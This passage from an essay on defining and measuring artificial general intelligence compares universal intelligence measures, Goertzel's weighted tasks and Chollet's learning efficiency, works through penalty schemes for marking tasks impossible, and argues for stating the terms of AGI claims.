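Both averages were well below the maximum reward of 1, and people found some of the most complex patterns very difficult. Both players also tended to earn less as the patterns became more complex. So the test wasn't too easy in the usual sense, but a program could match people far too easily. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues say they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent, and they tentatively conclude that the tests are not general enough.

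Part of the explanation is that Insa-Cabrera and colleagues had made the test easier for Q-learning. They chose its two settings by trying 400 combinations for 1,000 sessions each, and they replaced the very general class of environments in the theory with small worlds and repeating patterns. A harder test might have distinguished people from Q-learning, but not necessarily in people's favour. They doubt that people would cope well with more complex exercises of this kind, while Q-learning usually benefits from longer ones.

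The exercises were balanced and reward-sensitive, so these two conditions are not enough. They remove environments from which we learn nothing about an agent, but they don't ensure that the rest require many different abilities. A person in a world of nine cells has no chance to use language, knowledge of how objects behave or experience of other people.

### Choosing which worlds matter

Shane Legg and Joel Veness stayed closer to the original measure in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They used random programs in a minimal programming language as environments, limited the computation on each turn and averaged the rewards. The agents they tested included a random one, several that used Q-learning or similar methods, and MC-AIXI, a computable approximation of AIXI. The ranking was broadly what a specialist would expect, with MC-AIXI at the top and the random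 agent at the bottom.

Once someone fixes the machine and the resource limits, the universal measure can separate good learners from poor ones in practice. But a high score means doing well on random programs in one obscure language, and it isn't obvious why anyone else should care about them.

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "AGI", proposed weighting tasks by their relevance instead. Leaving out some details, his "pragmatic general intelligence" of an agent *π* is

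Σ *ν*(*μ*) × *γ*(*g*, *μ*) × *V*(*π*, *μ*, *g*),

where *ν*(*μ*) is the weight of the environment *μ*, *γ*(*g*, *μ*) is the weight of the goal *g* in that environment, and *V* is how well the agent achieves the goal there. If the weights reflect the homes, offices and hospitals that people know and the things they want to do in them, hostile environments that run a copy of the agent get almost no weight. Impossible goals may keep a little, since some people do want perpetual motion machines.

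This avoids much of the impossibility problem, but it can make the definition trivial. If 99% of the weight is on keeping one room at 20 °C, a thermostat scores at least 0.99. Goertzel also proposed measuring the breadth of environments and goals an agent can handle, on which the thermostat would score low, and a version that accounts for the resources an agent uses. Both still require someone to choose *ν* and *γ*.

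That choice depends partly on value judgements, such as whether caring for a sick relative should count for more than trading shares. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise proposals for universal intelligence for treating such decisions as purely technical. Goertzel's weights are just as open to dispute, but they appear explicitly in the formula.

### Measuring learning instead of skill

A table of stored answers can show any level of skill without having learned anything. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) therefore defines a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires skill over a chosen scope of tasks, given what was built into it, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks required it to generalise.

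In simplified form, a system that reaches the required skill on a task gets credit of

*GD*/(*P* + *E*),

and its intelligence is the weighted average over all the tasks in the scope. *GD* is the generalisation difficulty. *P* is the share of the solution that was built into the system, and *E* is the relevant information it gained from experience, measured on the same scale. Suppose *GD* is 0.8. A chess program whose makers built in the whole solution has *P* = 1 and *E* = 0, so it gets 0.8. A learner with *P* = 0.1 and *E* = 0.3 gets 2, even if it plays no better.

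As in Legg and Hutter's measure, an impossible task lowers the scores without changing the ranking. The stored table can still get credit, but much less than an efficient learner gets.

This definition doesn't measure usefulness. A system that could learn medicine in a week, but hasn't started, might be highly intelligent yet unable to treat anybody. The score also can't be calculated exactly, because the three quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity. Bennett regards Chollet's measure as a descendant of Legg and Hutter's and considers both highly subjective. Someone also has to choose the scope of tasks. Chollet chose a human-like one to compare people and machines fairly, and ARC's puzzles are his practical substitute for the formula. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are somewhat sceptical that the substitute does more good than harm, because it gives developers another benchmark on which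 to compete for the top score.

### Credit for recognising an impossible task

None of these repairs rewards a system for recognising that a task can't be done, although people value this ability highly. A good engineer asked to build a perpetual motion machine explains why it is impossible instead of spending a year trying.

The danger is the program that calls everything impossible. An examiner can discourage it with a penalty. Suppose a correct solution earns 1 point, correctly marking a task as impossible also earns 1, a failed attempt earns nothing, and marking a solvable task as impossible loses *c* points. A system that has no chance of solving a task, but thinks it is impossible with probability *q*, gains by saying so if *q* > *c*/(1 + *c*). If 20% of the tasks are impossible, the results are as follows:

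| Penalty *c* | Average score for calling every task impossible | Confidence needed before it pays to say "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | Any |
| 0.25 | 0 | More than 20% |
| 1 | −0.6 | More than 50% |
| 9 | −7 | More than 90% |

A penalty of 0.25 is enough to deter a program that can't tell possible tasks from impossible ones. But a program that notices that half of the long questions are impossible can raise its score by marking every long question as impossible, unless the penalty is at least 1. Raising the penalty to 9 would prevent many such tricks, but a system with good reason to be 80% sure that a question is impossible would then not mark it.

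The examiner can also remove the clues, for instance by setting tasks in pairs that look almost the same. If the shortest round trip through certain cities is 95 kilometres, one question could ask for a trip of at most 96 kilometres and another for a trip of at most 94. Neither the length nor the style of the questions then reveals which one can be solved. This works only if the examiner already knows the shortest trip.

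Requiring a proof of impossibility is safer still, but a proof may be much harder to find than the correct verdict.

However the scoring works, it can't require perfection. A task of the form "name a number of steps within which this program halts" has a solution exactly when the program halts. A system that solved every solvable task of this form and correctly marked the rest as impossible would decide the halting problem. So a definition that required a system either to do every task or to recognise that it can't be done would be impossible to meet, as was the definition it was meant to repair.

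### Stating the terms of every claim

Another approach is to keep the word "AGI" but require anyone who uses it to state what they mean, because small differences in wording can shift forecasts by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Aguilera Briones's framework includes questions about which humans, tasks and conditions a definition assumes. It also covers who wrote the definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result, whether outsiders can verify it and who may revise the threshold. This second set of questions is unusual, but OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, which until October 2025 let OpenAI decide whether it had achieved AGI, shows why they are needed.

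Majumdar's notation supplies the technical part. A complete claim might read: "This system matches the median professional on 90% of the tasks on this list, weighted by the hours people spent on them last year, for at most $10 and one hour per task." A critic could check whether any of the tasks are impossible, and a buyer could see that the list includes no nursing tasks.

A definition can state its terms and still be bad, although stating them exposes the problem. "AGI relative to adding two three-digit numbers" is explicit, but a pocket calculator would qualify. Readers would still have to judge whether the tasks justify calling a system AGI. A full statement also takes several lines, so headline writers would probably cut the terms first.

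Aguilera Briones also warns against treating the rival definitions as rough measurements of the same thing. Google DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities and Chollet's learning efficiency are three different quantities, "not three estimates of one quantity", and Bridgman would have agreed. Averaging the three results would make no more sense than averaging a person's height and weight.

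### Giving up the single goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want AI researchers to stop treating AGI as their guiding goal. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use it assume they want the same thing. They list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including handling many kinds of data, doing well on tasks unlike those in training, and performing in ways that surprise people. A system could have one of these properties without the others.

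They also describe a "generality debt". Developers who promise a tool that can do anything can put off deciding what it is for, who will use it and how to test it, but those decisions take more work the longer they wait.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen with help from more disciplines and communities. For example, a hospital might want a program that misses fewer tumours on a certain kind of scan than two radiologists working together. This task is clearly possible, and a program that does nothing would fail it.

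This avoids the dilemma by no longer asking about general intelligence. But we can't tell from a list of separate goals whether one system could pursue them all, or learn the next one without being rebuilt, which many people want to know. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings as a unifying goal, if the field does need one. That purpose is hard to fault, but it would be much harder to turn into a test than AGI is.

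### In defence of a rough term

Scientists often work for a long time with concepts they can't define precisely. Wang notes that the boundaries of physics, chemistry and biology formed gradually, without anyone defining them first. He would like a clear definition of intelligence, but he doesn't think research has to wait for one. Bennett describes AGI as an established and rigorous field, although its members disagree about what they are trying to build. Even Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a disputed concept can be useful. They give the example of privacy, where arguing about the concept's meaning helps people adapt it to new technology.

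How exact a definition must be depends on its use. Wang says that a descriptive definition of AI, as whatever AI researchers have been doing, is good enough for a reviewer deciding whether a paper fits a journal's scope. But he thinks a research project that adopted this definition as its objective would end in chaos. Similarly, a student can use the term "AGI" to choose a conference even if it isn't defined by a list of tasks or a pass mark.

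Anyone drafting a contract that transfers rights when AGI arrives, or a law that imposes duties on whoever builds it, has to specify the tasks, their weights, the pass mark and the budget. They then have to check that some possible system could pass and that a simple device such as a thermostat could not.
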